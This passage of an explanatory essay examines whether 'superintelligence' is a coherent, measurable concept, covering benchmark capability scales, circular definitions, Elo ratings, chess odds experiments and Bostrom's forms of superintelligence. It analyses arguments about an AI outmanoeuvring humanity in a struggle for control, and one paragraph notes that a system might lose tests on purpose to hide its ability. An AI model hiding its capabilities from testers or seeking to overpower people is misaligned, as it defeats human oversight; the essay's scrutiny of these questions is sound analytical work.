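Dominance therefore needs a restricted list of tasks, such as those people care about. Agreeing on a list is easier than agreeing on a weight for each task, but the list can still be wrong. Dominitz and Manski warn that people who consider too few possible states of the world will wrongly treat some options as dominated. Similarly, an incomplete list of tasks can make one mind seem to dominate another when it doesn't.

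### Hardness as a replacement

Keith Adams, an investor who helped start Facebook's AI research lab, would rather talk about hardness than intelligence. In his essay for the venture firm Pebblebed, *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, he claims that mathematics and computer science have no concept of intelligence that would let anyone prove theorems about it, compute its limits or test for it.

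Adams proposes using computational hardness, which concerns how much time and memory a problem requires as it gets larger. An example is deciding whether any route through a given set of cities is shorter than a given distance. This problem is NP-complete, which means roughly that a proposed answer can be checked efficiently, but nobody knows an efficient way to find one in every case. He argues that such problems would constrain a superintelligence as they constrain us, and that people could build barriers out of them, as cryptographers already do.

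His claim about theorems is too strong. The Legg-Hutter score is a mathematical object, and Leike and Hutter proved theorems about it, though the theorems mostly show weaknesses in it. His claim about testing is better supported, since nobody can compute the score exactly.

But hardness can't replace intelligence, because it classifies problems and we want to compare the systems that solve them. We can know that a routing problem is NP-complete without knowing whether a child, a delivery firm or an AI will find the shortest route through thirty cities. A superintelligence would only have to do much better than people, who face the same computational limits. Genewein and colleagues also point out that these limits are often worst-case bounds, and that approximate solutions often work well with far less computing. For example, a delivery firm can usually accept a route 1% longer than the best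 one.

Adams acknowledges that nobody has proved NP-complete problems are hard, although he thinks every serious researcher believes they are. Hard problems may still be useful for containing AI, but they don't make "more intelligent" meaningless.

### A common factor in people and AI models

Whether a single scale is useful is partly an empirical question. If abilities tend to rise and fall together, one number can summarise many of them fairly well, and the exact weight given to each ability matters less.

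People who do well on one kind of cognitive test tend to do well on others. The psychologist Charles Spearman observed this in 1904 and proposed a common factor called g, for general intelligence. A single factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in people's scores across a set of tests. This gives "clever" a real but loose meaning. Someone with an excellent vocabulary is probably better than average at spatial puzzles, but plenty of people are good at one and bad at the other. The correlation doesn't show that the brain has a single general-purpose faculty.

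Machines needn't follow the same pattern, since engineers can build a calculator that does nothing but arithmetic. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tested whether a single number could summarise the abilities of AI models, most of them language models. They collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, and fitted this formula:

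score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, so a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 has an estimated capability of 1.60, and GPT-5 has 2.65. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and an α of 3, the formula predicts a score of about 23% for GPT-4 and 88% for GPT-5.

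The formula fit the scores well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it had an average R² of 0.81, where R² measures how much of the variation a formula explains. The capability number also predicted the length of tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take people. The R² for these predictions was 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for predictions from individual benchmarks.

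The research group Epoch AI uses the same approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which it updates as new results come in. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and the scale has no maximum. OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, in September 2024. Since then, the highest score has risen by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI. The rate for non-reasoning models is 6 points a year.

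Epoch AI also compared how 17 benchmarks rank models. The median correlation between two benchmarks' rankings was 0.73, where 1 means identical order. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. A model's rank on one benchmark therefore predicts its rank on a different kind of benchmark almost as well as it predicts its rank on another of the same kind.

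The age range of the models partly explains these correlations. Epoch AI notes that correlations are higher for benchmarks that cover many years of models, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. Developers have improved their methods and used more computing power, which could raise unrelated skills together. The correlations are therefore not a good reason to infer that models have a single inner faculty of intelligence. But a 2026 model can still be ranked above a 2023 one, because it is better at nearly everything on the list.

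Researchers also disagree about how many factors there are. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts a 2023 study that found three factors in language models (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) with another that year that found only one. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks probably lean towards subjects such as mathematics and reasoning. Their scale also compares models only with one another. A person who matched a model at coding could be far better at handling objects and far worse at recalling facts, so placing humans on the same scale would hide such differences.

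### Uneven profiles

AI models are far above humans at some tasks and below them at others, and their strengths and weaknesses differ from model to model. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found one large general component in benchmark scores and a second of borderline significance. Models high on the second component were good at agentic tasks but bad at vision and mathematics, a pattern common in Anthropic's Claude models at the time. Similarly, Ho and colleagues' formula underestimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on a coding benchmark and overestimated the scores of several Claude models on a benchmark involving images.

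A more important weakness of today's models is their limited ability to learn from experience. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) introduced a benchmark that tests this ability with a complex board game, and reported that AI struggles with it. Most people who lose at a new board game play better the second time.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that intelligence consists of many skills but don't think this is much of an objection to ranking minds. In *Doesn't intelligence consist of multiple skills?*, on the website for *If Anyone Builds It*, they imagine a brother who composes better music than his sister, while she writes better novels. There is no obvious way to say which is smarter. But if she were better at two thousand things and he were better at one, they think it would be a little silly to insist that the two were equally smart. They add that predicting AI's impact doesn't require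 assigning every system an exact level of intelligence, because the impact depends on whether AI surpasses people at skills of great practical importance.

Suppose a sister scores 0.3 higher than her brother on each of two thousand skills and 0.3 lower on one other. He would rank as more intelligent only if that one skill counted for more than all the others combined. Hardly anyone would defend that weighting, so it is reasonable to rank her as more intelligent even though she isn't better at everything.

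But this reply works only if the two thousand skills are substantially different from one another. A pocket calculator beats everyone at two thousand different multiplications, but these count as one skill. Ho and colleagues' calculation has a similar problem, because splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight without adding any questions.

A single weakness can also outweigh many strengths. Suppose a project has ten steps, all of which must succeed. An AI that succeeds 99% of the time at nine of them but only 10% of the time at the last will finish about 9% of its projects. A person who succeeds 90% of the time at every step will finish about 35%, despite being worse at nine of the steps. If the AI does the nine steps and the person does the last one, they will finish about 82%. An uneven AI can therefore be very powerful with a little human help but unreliable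 alone, and a count of the skills at which it beats people would not show this.

Even a clear ranking doesn't measure the size of the gaps. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares Epoch's index to IQ, where going from 85 to 100 isn't really the same increase in intelligence as going from 115 to 130. The modelling assumptions determine the size of each step. "Twice as intelligent" and Alexandr Wang's "1000x smarter" therefore have no definite meaning on such a scale.

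The margin in "far more capable" can still be measured in hours, error rates or numbers of people on particular tasks, as in DeepMind's comparison with tens of thousands of experts. If a system does in a week what takes a good laboratory ten years, and does about as well in every other field, people can reasonably call the gap enormous without agreeing on a unit of intelligence.

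## Whether "extremely clever" is a circular definition

When people call the definition of superintelligence circular, they may be making any of four complaints:

- "Superintelligent" and "extremely clever" mean the same thing, so using one to define the other tells us nothing.
- "Intelligence" doesn't explain how a machine would achieve anything, so "it would win because it is so intelligent" is empty.
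- Believers define superintelligence so that it can't fail, which makes "it would outwit us" true whatever the facts are.
- Nobody could recognise a superintelligence without being at least as clever.

The complaint about failure matters most, because some arguments that superintelligence is dangerous contain that mistake. The other complaints are each partly right, but none makes the idea incoherent.

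### Replacing a word with its synonym

A definition is circular if people must already understand the word to understand its definition. Defining superintelligence as "an extremely clever system" is nearly circular, because anyone who can't tell whether a machine is intelligent probably can't tell whether it is clever either. The definition also doesn't specify which tasks the system must do, which humans it must outperform, by how much, or with what resources.

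The fuller definitions avoid this circularity by describing performance. To apply DeepMind's definition, a judge would compare a system's results with what tens of thousands of experts could achieve in ten years. The judge could do this for proofs, bridge designs or contracts without using the word "clever" or a theory of intelligence.

Good's definition requires the machine to surpass "any man however clever". Here "clever" describes the people in the comparison, and "any man" alone would cover the same people. Similarly, "a stone that nobody can lift, however strong" describes a definite set of stones, even for someone with no theory of strength.

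Many useful words describe what a thing can do and leave open how it does it. A substance is soluble in water if it would dissolve when put in water, and poisonous if a small dose would harm whoever swallowed it. People sorted substances this way long before chemists could explain the results. They could be wrong about a particular powder, which wouldn't be possible if the definitions were empty.

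The blogger Scott Alexander compares intelligence with strength in *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023). "Mike Tyson is stronger than my grandmother" is shorthand for many claims: he would lift more, grip harder, and beat her at boxing and wrestling. The word "stronger" is useful only because these abilities tend to go together. Alexander puts the correlation between the grip strength of a person's two hands at 0.76, and between math and verbal scores on the SAT, an American university entrance test, at 0.72. On those figures, "clever" is about as useful a word as "strong", at least for people.

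### "Betterness" and "magic"

A definition can be clear and still explain nothing. In *The Betterness Explosion*, Hanson (2011) imagines someone discovering a theory of "betterness" and using it to become better at everything, including improving the theory. After several rounds, this person is good enough at business, politics and war to take over the world. Nobody worries about this happening. "Better" mostly describes what people want, and there is little reason to expect a single powerful theory of it.

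Hanson thinks that people who fear an intelligence explosion use "intelligence" in nearly the same way. In his view, an intelligent person, company or machine has many useful abilities, so making it much more intelligent means improving most of those abilities. There is rarely a quick way to do that. He allows an exception for removing a handicap, as when a heavily drugged person gets better at almost everything once the drug wears off.

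In a 2014 post, Hanson also compared superintelligence to industry. Someone in the year 1000 who heard that "industry" was coming, and that it involved iron and coal, might have pictured a single object that a blacksmith could forge. Industry actually needed thousands of inventions in thousands of places, and Hanson expects the same of superintelligence.

These arguments concern how fast one project could reach superintelligence, not whether the concept is meaningful. Hanson treats it as meaningful. In the same 2014 post, he defines intelligence as the ability to do mental tasks, averaged over many tasks, and finds it plausible that machines will eventually do nearly all of them better than people. He doesn't accept that a small project could go from losing to a single person to overpowering the world within weeks, because it would have to innovate faster than everyone else combined.

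Hanson's claim that broad improvement is rarely quick has held up less well. As Alexander describes it, many AI researchers used to think that progress would need slow, specialised work by linguists and neuroscientists, and that hoping to add a lump of "intelligence" was like hoping to build a car by cramming horsepower under the bonnet. OpenAI trained bigger networks on more data, and the networks improved at many things at once. GPT-4, for example, beat GPT-3 on both halves of the SAT. This was fairly close to a general method for making a machine better. But it took years and enormous sums, and rival companies soon copied it, so Hanson's doubt that one small project could leave everyone else behind holds up better than his comparison with betterness.

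Alexander's mundane example of an explosion is a box of steroids with a very tight lid. Anyone strong enough to open it can take the steroids and become stronger still. A "strength explosion" is therefore a coherent idea, but, as he points out about intelligence, that doesn't mean it will happen.

In *The Futility of Intelligence*, XiXiDu, a pseudonymous member of the discussion forum LessWrong, more bluntly proposes two tests for any sentence that uses "intelligence" as an explanation. The first is to delete the word. "The AI will use its superhuman intelligence to invent nanotechnology and take over the world" becomes "The AI will invent nanotechnology and take over the world", which seems to make the same prediction. The second is to replace it with "magic". If it is just as convincing to say that an AI would get control of factories through the internet by "superhuman magic" as by "superhuman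 intelligence", the original sentence gave no reason to expect the AI to succeed.

The best reply in the comments on the post compares "intelligent" with "fast". Saying that a cheetah won a race because it was fast leaves out its muscles and metabolism, but it rules out a head start and lazy opponents as explanations. Likewise, saying that General Lee won battles because he was intelligent rules out bigger armies, better weapons and luck. Another reader pointed out that the deletion test fails if the AI is supposed to do something nobody can foresee. Very few of the unforeseeable things a machine might do would give it control of anything, and "intelligence" is the name for whatever picks out those few.

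Calling something intelligent, unlike calling it magic, also lets us predict the limits of its advantage. Intelligence should help with planning a conquest but hardly at all with lifting heavy objects, and it should stop helping once people know the best possible play. For instance, draughts is a draw if both sides play perfectly, so a person with the solution on a laptop could draw against any opponent, however brilliant.

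Showing that intelligence was the cause in a particular case is harder. One in sixteen ordinary generals would win four evenly matched battles in a row by luck. A reader of *The Futility of Intelligence* replied that such a streak still makes skill about 93% likely, if skill and luck were equally likely beforehand. But brilliant generals are rare. Suppose that 16 out of 1,600 generals are brilliant and never lose an even battle, and that the other 1,584 win half the time. About 99 of the ordinary ones will win four in a row, so a general with that record has only a 14% chance of being brilliant. After ten wins in a row, the chance is 91%. "He won because he was brilliant" is therefore a real hypothesis, but a few victories aren't enough to establish it.

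XiXiDu is right that "superhuman intelligence" doesn't supply a mechanism, and that anyone who expects an AI to invent nanotechnology needs evidence that the technology is possible, that the AI could get the laboratory work done and that nobody would stop it. But the term was never meant to provide a mechanism or that evidence. As one reader put it, someone who called a rock "iron ore" before modern chemistry was saying that people could get iron from it, not explaining why.

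### When winning is part of the definition

In a familiar argument, a critic suggests a way to contain a superintelligence, such as cutting its power, and a believer replies that a real superintelligence would have seen that coming. The believer can give the same reply to every suggestion, because the believer doesn't count any machine that people can defeat as a superintelligence. This makes the claim that people can't contain a superintelligence true by definition, so we learn nothing about machines from it.

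Written out in full, the argument from definition to danger has these steps:

1. A superintelligence outperforms humans at every cognitive task.
2. Outmanoeuvring humanity in a struggle for control is a cognitive task.
3. So a superintelligence would outmanoeuvre humanity.
4. Companies will probably build a superintelligence.
5. So companies will probably build something that would outmanoeuvre humanity.

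The argument is valid, and step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2, but step 4 begs the question. If outmanoeuvring humanity is one of the tasks, good evidence that companies will build a superintelligence must include evidence that they will build a machine able to outmanoeuvre humanity, which is the point in dispute. In practice, people support step 4 with exam results and software benchmarks, which are evidence for a much weaker kind of system.

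The argument reads differently when the contest isn't in the definition:

1. A superintelligence outperforms the best experts at a specified list of tasks, which doesn't include defeating humanity.
2. Companies will probably build a system that meets this definition.
3. In a struggle for control under specified conditions, such a system would probably beat us.
4. So there is a substantial chance that companies will build a system that would beat us.

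Now steps 2 and 3 are separate claims about the world, and either could be false. The evidence for step 2 would come from the record of AI progress. The evidence for step 3 would include the security of computer networks, how much the system could do without physical help from people, and how quickly people would notice. Whether the system would ever start such a struggle is a further question.

Some invented numbers show the error in mixing the two versions. Suppose an analyst puts the chance of step 2, "companies will build it", at 80%, and the chance of step 3, "it would win", at 50% given step 2. The conclusion then has a 40% chance. If she instead includes winning in the definition, step 3 becomes certain, but step 2 drops to 40% because only half of the systems she had in mind now qualify. The conclusion still has a 40% chance, because the new definition only moves the doubt from step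 3 to step 2. Someone who mixes the versions combines the 80% from the first with the certainty from the second, and wrongly concludes that there is an 80% chance of building something that would beat us.

Some definitions do include winning against humanity. "Takeover-capable AI" does so explicitly, as does the half of the Sanders–Casar bill that covers any AI able to destroy or disempower humanity. That is reasonable in a law or a defence plan meant to cover exactly those systems, but the definition then can't serve as evidence that such a system is possible. DeepMind's definition is safer because an AI that beats tens of thousands of experts with 2010 technology might still lose to eight billion people with today's.

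### Limits on any intelligence

"Superintelligent" would also guarantee victory if it meant "able to do anything". Genewein and colleagues reject that reading and list six kinds of limit that would apply to any superintelligence:

- **Physics.** Signals can't travel faster than light, and erasing information takes a minimum amount of energy.
- **Real time.** Experiments on organisms, economies or the weather take as long as they take, unless someone can simulate them precisely enough.
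- **Physical manipulation.** Building things uses time, energy and materials, and some arrangements of matter are impossible to build with finite resources.
- **Ignorance.** Incomplete knowledge and imprecise measurements limit what anyone can predict or control.
- **Complexity.** Some problems need impractical amounts of computing, at least in the worst case.
- **Logic.** No program can work out, for every other program, whether it will ever finish running.

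Pinball shows how severe the limit on prediction can be. According to the research group AI Impacts, the uncertainty in a ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits one of the discs. After 12 bounces it has grown by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, so an error the size of an atom has become one the size of a disc. Measuring the ball's position a thousand times more accurately lets a player predict only about four more bounces, because 5^4 is 625 and 5^5 is 3,125.

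A machine that knew everything about mechanics still couldn't predict the fiftieth bounce. This wouldn't disqualify it as a superintelligence, because people can't predict that bounce either. The list rules out omnipotence, but Genewein and colleagues warn that it doesn't settle whether a superintelligence could do particular things, such as "curing" ageing or simulating a whole human brain.

### Measuring ability before the contest

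Biologists have dealt with a very similar complaint. If "the fittest" means "those that survive", then "survival of the fittest" means only that survivors survive. Biologists answered by measuring the traits that make an animal fit separately from whether it lives. Peter and Rosemary Grant's team, for example, had measured the beaks of finches on a small Galápagos island before a drought in 1977. The drought left mostly large, hard seeds to eat, and finches with beaks deep enough to crack them survived at a higher rate. The result could have been different. Fitness in this sense also doesn't guarantee survival, since an owl can eat a finch with a deep beak.

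The same approach works for superintelligence in principle. Testers would measure a system's ability on tasks other than the contest people are worried about, decide whether it qualified as superintelligent, and only then ask how it would do in that contest. If it lost, it would keep the label, and the loss would show something about how much the ability helps. This removes the circularity, but the data would still be missing, because nobody can run a thousand struggles between humanity and a machine the way biologists can count thousands of finch births and deaths.

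Chess players have plenty of data. Their rating system, which the physicist Arpad Elo designed, predicts a player's expected score from the gap between two ratings:

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

R_A and R_B are the two players' ratings, and E_A is player A's expected score per game, with a win counting as 1 and a draw as 0.5. Players with equal ratings each expect 0.5. A player rated 400 points higher expects 1 / (1 + 0.1), or 0.91, and one rated 800 points higher expects 1 / (1 + 0.01), or 0.99.

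After each game the organisers update the ratings:

new rating = old rating + K × (actual score − expected score)

In the Elo system, K sets how much one game can change a player's rating. If K is 20 and the favourite is 400 points ahead, a win adds only 1.8 points to the favourite's rating and a loss takes away 18.2. Players who keep doing worse than their ratings predict soon have lower ratings, so failed predictions are corrected instead of explained away.

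"She will win because she has a higher rating" isn't circular, even though ratings come from winning, because the rating is based on old games and the prediction is about a new one, possibly against someone she has never met. If Ann scores 75% against Bob, and Bob scores 75% against Carla, the formula predicts that Ann will score 90% against Carla. That could easily have been false. In a game like rock, paper, scissors, Ann's strategy might beat Bob's and Bob's beat Carla's while Carla's beat Ann's, and ratings would be no use for predicting who wins.

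Yudkowsky makes this point in his short story *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*. Mr Humman, a small-town chess player, gives himself a 40% chance against a visiting master rated 2400. A young woman tells him that this would require a rating of 2330, which he doesn't have. He protests that players have different strengths and that nobody's brain contains an engine with a single number on it. The master then beats him while editing an essay and playing two other people. The young woman later tells Humman that ratings don't need such an engine. They work because players who beat strong opponents also tend to beat weaker ones, even if the results depend on dozens of separate skills.

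The ratings of chess programs are a more extreme case. Stockfish is rated about 3700, while the highest rating a human has reached is 2882, according to *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)*. A gap of 818 points gives the stronger player an expected score of 0.99 per game. Chess programs mostly play one another, so the exact gap is uncertain, but the programs are clearly stronger. By 2016, no human had won a game against a top program for almost a decade, according to nem's *Just how good are modern chess computers*.

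*Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence* points out that Stockfish beats every human even though it doesn't understand every position better than every human does. By the same reasoning, an AI might win a struggle for control without being better than people in every field. Meeting a definition of superintelligence may not be necessary to win, and it may not be enough either.

### Predicting the result without the moves

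There is an old puzzle about how people could know what something much cleverer than themselves would do. Vernor Vinge once tried to write a story about the first human with artificially amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it and told him nobody else could write it either. Similarly, anyone who could predict every move of the chess computer Deep Blue could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves.

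Yet people often make confident predictions about better players. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky says he is too weak at chess to tell Garry Kasparov's likely moves from those of an ordinary grandmaster. His belief that Kasparov is better amounts to a prediction that Kasparov would win, which a few games could prove wrong. He compares this to a friend driving him to the airport in an unfamiliar city. He can't predict any of the turns, but he can predict that they will arrive, because he knows that his friend knows the roads and wants him to catch the flight.

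This state of mind is called *Vingean uncertainty*, which the LessWrong article of that title defines as becoming less sure of an agent's actions and more sure of their result. Coin tosses seem to undermine the idea, because they fit the same pattern and nobody would call a coin intelligent. In *[SEQ RERUN] Belief in Intelligence*, a later discussion of Yudkowsky's essay, one reader objected that nobody can predict a single fair toss, but anyone can predict that a long series will come out close to half heads.

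*Vingean uncertainty* gives an example of predicting an outcome without predicting the moves that lead to it. Suppose a spectator who has no idea what Deep Blue will do gives each of its 20 legal moves a 5% chance. A second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random with those same chances. The spectator's forecast for the next move is the same for both programs, but she should expect Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose badly. Her forecast that Deep Blue will win comes from knowing the program's goal and how good it is at achieving it, whereas a forecast for the total number of heads in a series of coin tosses comes from adding up the forecasts for each toss.

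So it isn't mysterious or circular to say that a superintelligence would win some contest by means nobody can foresee, as long as the speaker knows what it is aiming for and has some independent reason to think it is good enough to win. Yudkowsky had both when he predicted that his driver would reach the airport. But nobody knows the aims of an AI that hasn't been built, and the evidence about its ability has to come from tests on something else.

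### From the chessboard to open contests

Chess strongly favours cleverness, because both sides start with equal forces, see the whole board and take turns under rules that neither can change. In *When do brains beat brawn in chess*, the blogger titotal tested what happens when the forces are unequal. Rated about 1100, titotal had roughly a one in a million chance of beating Stockfish in a normal game. The blogger's win rate was 2% when Stockfish started without a rook, about 50% when it started without its two bishops, and 90% when it started without its queen. By titotal's estimate, removing the two bishops offset a rating gap of more than 2,400 points.

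People currently have nearly all the factories, armies and power stations, which correspond to the pieces in the experiment. If its result carried over directly, even an enormous advantage in ability might not be enough for a machine that started with very little.

Later results make *When do brains beat brawn in chess* look less reassuring. Its readers pointed to LeelaQueenOdds, an engine built to play without its queen against opponents who make mistakes. Stockfish plays as if its opponent will find the best replies, and a missing queen is hopeless against perfect play, so it has little reason to set traps. LeelaQueenOdds does set traps, and it does extremely well. One fairly strong player, rated around 2100 on Lichess, described being crushed in games that should have been easy wins. The value of a material advantage therefore depends on how well the side with less material understands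 its opponent, and an experiment with one engine can badly underestimate what another can do.

Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, points out that a novice playing against a strong engine can't imagine everything it might do on the board, but does know that it won't knock the board over. A conflict in the wider world has no agreed list of legal moves. This helps whichever side is better at finding moves the other hasn't thought of, and it also means that nobody can calculate the odds from a rating.

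Cleverness may help little in some contests. *Playing in the dark*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of the Vietnam War. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, brought in brilliant young analysts known as the Whiz Kids. They had no reliable way to measure progress, and the result was a catastrophe. The essay also suggests that a superintelligence might be unable to settle disputes about legitimacy and obligation, since these may have no solution to discover.

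The Whiz Kids case shows that being brilliant at analysis doesn't make people good at winning wars, but we can learn much less from it about superintelligence. They were perhaps a little cleverer than their opponents at some things, and they knew far less about Vietnam. Most definitions of superintelligence require a system to be better than people at nearly everything. Bostrom's 1998 version specifically includes social skills and wisdom, so a machine that was superb at statistics but poor at judging people wouldn't qualify.

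Chess shows that ability can be measured, that the measurements can predict new results, and that an able player can beat people in ways they don't foresee. But we can't work out from chess how many factories or soldiers a given amount of ability is worth. That would require evidence from contests more like the one in question, such as attacks on well-defended computer networks, negotiations or military exercises.

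### Recognising something cleverer than oneself

For many tasks, people could judge a superintelligence's work without being as intelligent, because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. The remaining complaint, that people couldn't identify a superintelligence without an equal mind, therefore fails for those tasks. A child who knows the rules of chess can see that Kasparov has given checkmate. The organisers of chess engine tournaments can't play nearly as well as the engines, but they can learn which engine is stronger just by recording the results.

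A verifier is anything that can distinguish right answers from wrong ones. One example is Lean, a language for writing proofs so that a computer can check every step. One recent achievement that Genewein and colleagues mention is an AI-generated Lean proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the speed advantage of quantum computers. People can know that such a proof is correct without being able to discover it or even follow all of it. Another is the conversion of Bun, a software project of half a million lines, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. Programmers can run the new version to see whether it works.

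People can sometimes recognise great ability without knowing what it is for. *Vingean uncertainty* suggests that if explorers found a huge alien machine with superconducting cables, they could tell that the cables carried power efficiently and infer that the builders were very capable, even if they did not know the machine's purpose. A reader of *The Futility of Intelligence* imagines trying to thwart a superintelligence and tripping at the crucial moment over one of a handful of rocks it had placed in the right spots. The explanation of how it did this might take three months to read and check, but would then seem like common sense and close observation, applied over and over.

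The circularity complaint is much stronger when answers can't be checked independently. If an AI recommends an economic policy that should pay off in thirty years, a less capable listener may have no way to tell deep insight from a confident mistake. Even after thirty years, one success could be luck, as it could be for a general who wins four battles. Detailed predictions made in advance are better evidence than persuasive explanations afterwards, because lucky guesses are rarely right about many details.

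Testers also depend on the system trying its best. A strong chess player can lose to a beginner on purpose, and those losses wouldn't show how well she can play. A good result shows that a system has at least a certain level of ability, but a poor result shows a lack of ability only if the system had no reason to hide what it can do.

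## Whether superintelligence would differ from human intelligence in kind or in degree

A system that did far better than people on every test might owe its results to speed, to numbers or to better thinking. Bostrom's 2014 book treats these as separate forms of superintelligence:

- A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster.
- A collective superintelligence joins many smaller minds, as a firm does on a smaller scale.
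- A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice, even if it is no faster than they are at the things they can do.

*Superintelligence 5*, a chapter summary from the book's online reading group, compares improving intelligence to improving at baking. A baker can bake a cake faster, bake more cakes or bake better ones.

A difference in speed is the easiest to picture. In a passage reproduced in *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024), Bostrom says that a mind running a million times faster than ours would do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. (A thousand years is about 8.8 million hours, so the day would last just under nine hours.) He adds that to a mind running ten thousand times faster than ours, a dropped teacup would seem to take several hours to reach the carpet, though a fall from table height would seem to take only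 about one hour.

Quality is harder to define. Pablo and Leo's *Quality superintelligence* defines a quality superintelligence as a system at least as fast as a typical human mind "but qualitatively much more intelligent", without explaining "qualitatively". An early mailing-list *FAQ* on superintelligence is more helpful, pointing out that speeding up a dog's brain would not make it equivalent to a human's. By the same reasoning, some people think there could be minds that no human brain would match at any speed.

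Bostrom thinks each form of superintelligence could eventually lead to the others. The forms therefore have the same indirect reach, although they differ in direct reach, meaning what each can do by itself. For example, a speed superintelligence could do a thousand subjective years of design work on a better-quality mind within a day, unless it had to wait for slow experiments.

### The comparison with apes

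Bostrom argues for quality superintelligence mainly from the gap between humans and other animals. A chimpanzee's brain uses the same kinds of cells as ours and runs at about the same speed. Its size and wiring differ from ours, but a machine's could differ much more. Yet chimpanzees have no mathematics, and ten thousand of them probably wouldn't produce any in a century. If a fairly small change in design made that much difference once, another might too.

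Much of the human lead may come from culture, though. No one person invented metallurgy or medicine, and an engineer who grew up without teachers would build very little. According to *Bostrom flies by an issue that's very important*, Bostrom replies that isolated hunter-gatherer bands also have impressive skills without belonging to a giant network of minds. This shows that a large society isn't necessary. But even a band of fifty people inherits language and toolmaking from thousands of earlier generations, so the example can't separate the effects of a better brain from those of a long tradition. Probably the better brain made the tradition possible, and most of the benefit took tens of thousands of years to arrive.

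The comparison between chimpanzees and humans is also only one example. Evolution produced a large improvement on chimpanzee intelligence, but there may not be another large improvement beyond human intelligence. Similarly, heating water from 90 to 110 degrees Celsius turns it into steam, but heating it another 20 degrees only makes the steam hotter.

Bostrom's other analogy is with people who have or lack a particular mental ability. We take in a visual scene at a glance because much of the brain is specialised for vision, but we have to work through a computer program slowly, with general reasoning. A machine could have something like a visual system for programs, and notice a mistake in fifty thousand lines as easily as we notice a cow in a field. This claim seems more modest than the one about apes, and easier to believe.

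### Four meanings of "in kind"

People who say that a superintelligence would be a different kind of mind could mean that:

- it would work by a new mechanism
- it would reach results that people couldn't reach in any amount of time
- it would reach results that people couldn't reach in practice, with the lifetimes and resources they have
- it would reach results that people couldn't understand, even with the results in front of them

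The table applies each meaning to the ape comparison and to Bostrom's three forms.

| Comparison | New mechanism | Unreachable in any amount of time | Unreachable in practice | Impossible to understand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human against chimpanzee | Partly: same cells, different organisation | Yes, without altering the chimpanzee's brain | Yes | Yes |
| Speed superintelligence against human | No | No | Yes | No, given enough time |
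| Collective superintelligence against human | Only in its organisation | No | Yes | Perhaps, for any one person |
| Quality superintelligence against human | Possibly | Disputed | Yes, by definition | Disputed |

The dispute about "any amount of time" starts from a note in Bostrom's book. With enough paper, a person can carry out the steps of a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that can compute anything any other computer can. So if a quality superintelligence is a computer program, a person with enough time could do by hand whatever it does. *Bostrom flies by an issue that's very important* asks whether a quality superintelligence would then differ from a speed superintelligence.

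The same reasoning would make chimpanzees the same in kind as humans. Some Turing machines that can run any program have fewer than thirty rules, each telling the operator which symbol to write and which way to move. If a trainer could teach a chimpanzee to follow these rules, it could in principle work out the consequences of quantum theory, a few symbols a day, without understanding any of the theory. The ability to carry out a computation in principle is therefore a poor test of whether two minds are the same in kind.

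The most explicit proposal for a new mechanism is Chae (2026), in *Emergence of Superintelligence from Collective Near-Critical Dynamics in Reentrant Neural Fields*. Chae models cognition as a point moving through a space with a very large number of dimensions, N. Some disturbances to the motion die away quickly and others slowly, and the slow ones let the whole system act together. The share of slow ones is:

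W = ∫₀^c ρ(λ) dλ

Here λ is the rate at which a disturbance dies away, ρ(λ) is the distribution of those rates, and c is a small cut-off. Chae calls the system superintelligent if W doesn't shrink towards zero as N grows and if the system's overall activity stays stable.

On Chae's account, superintelligence would be a separate state, as ice is separate from water, whereas Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI as IA*, observe that people typically explain it as just "more of the same". Chae deliberately leaves performance out of the criterion, so a system could meet it and still lose at noughts and crosses. Using the criterion to predict what a machine could do would require separate evidence that slow disturbances make a system more capable.

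The sociologist of science Harry Collins sees a difference in kind that favours humans. In *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*, he accepts that computers can make discoveries that people lack the speed and endurance to make, but only on closed problems, such as playing games with fixed rules or analysing data that someone has already cleaned. Scientists at the frontier have to agree on what counts as data, and they invent new language for problems nobody foresaw. Collins thinks this requires belonging to a community of practising scientists. He may be right about a model that only reads what scientists have written, but it is less clear that his argument applies to agents that run experiments and argue with scientists about the results.

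### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, denies that any mind could be as far above us as we are above ants. He thinks people are universal explainers, able in principle to understand anything that can be understood. In his Dwarkesh Podcast interview, *David Deutsch*, he argues the point separately for hardware and software.

On hardware, he argues that a brain can run any program a computer can, limited only by speed and memory, and that people can extend both. If someone builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking. He gives the same answer to the idea that some ability, such as mathematical insight or love, needs a special piece of brain. Such a piece would communicate with the rest of the brain through electrical and chemical signals, so an artificial device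 that computed the right signals could replace it.

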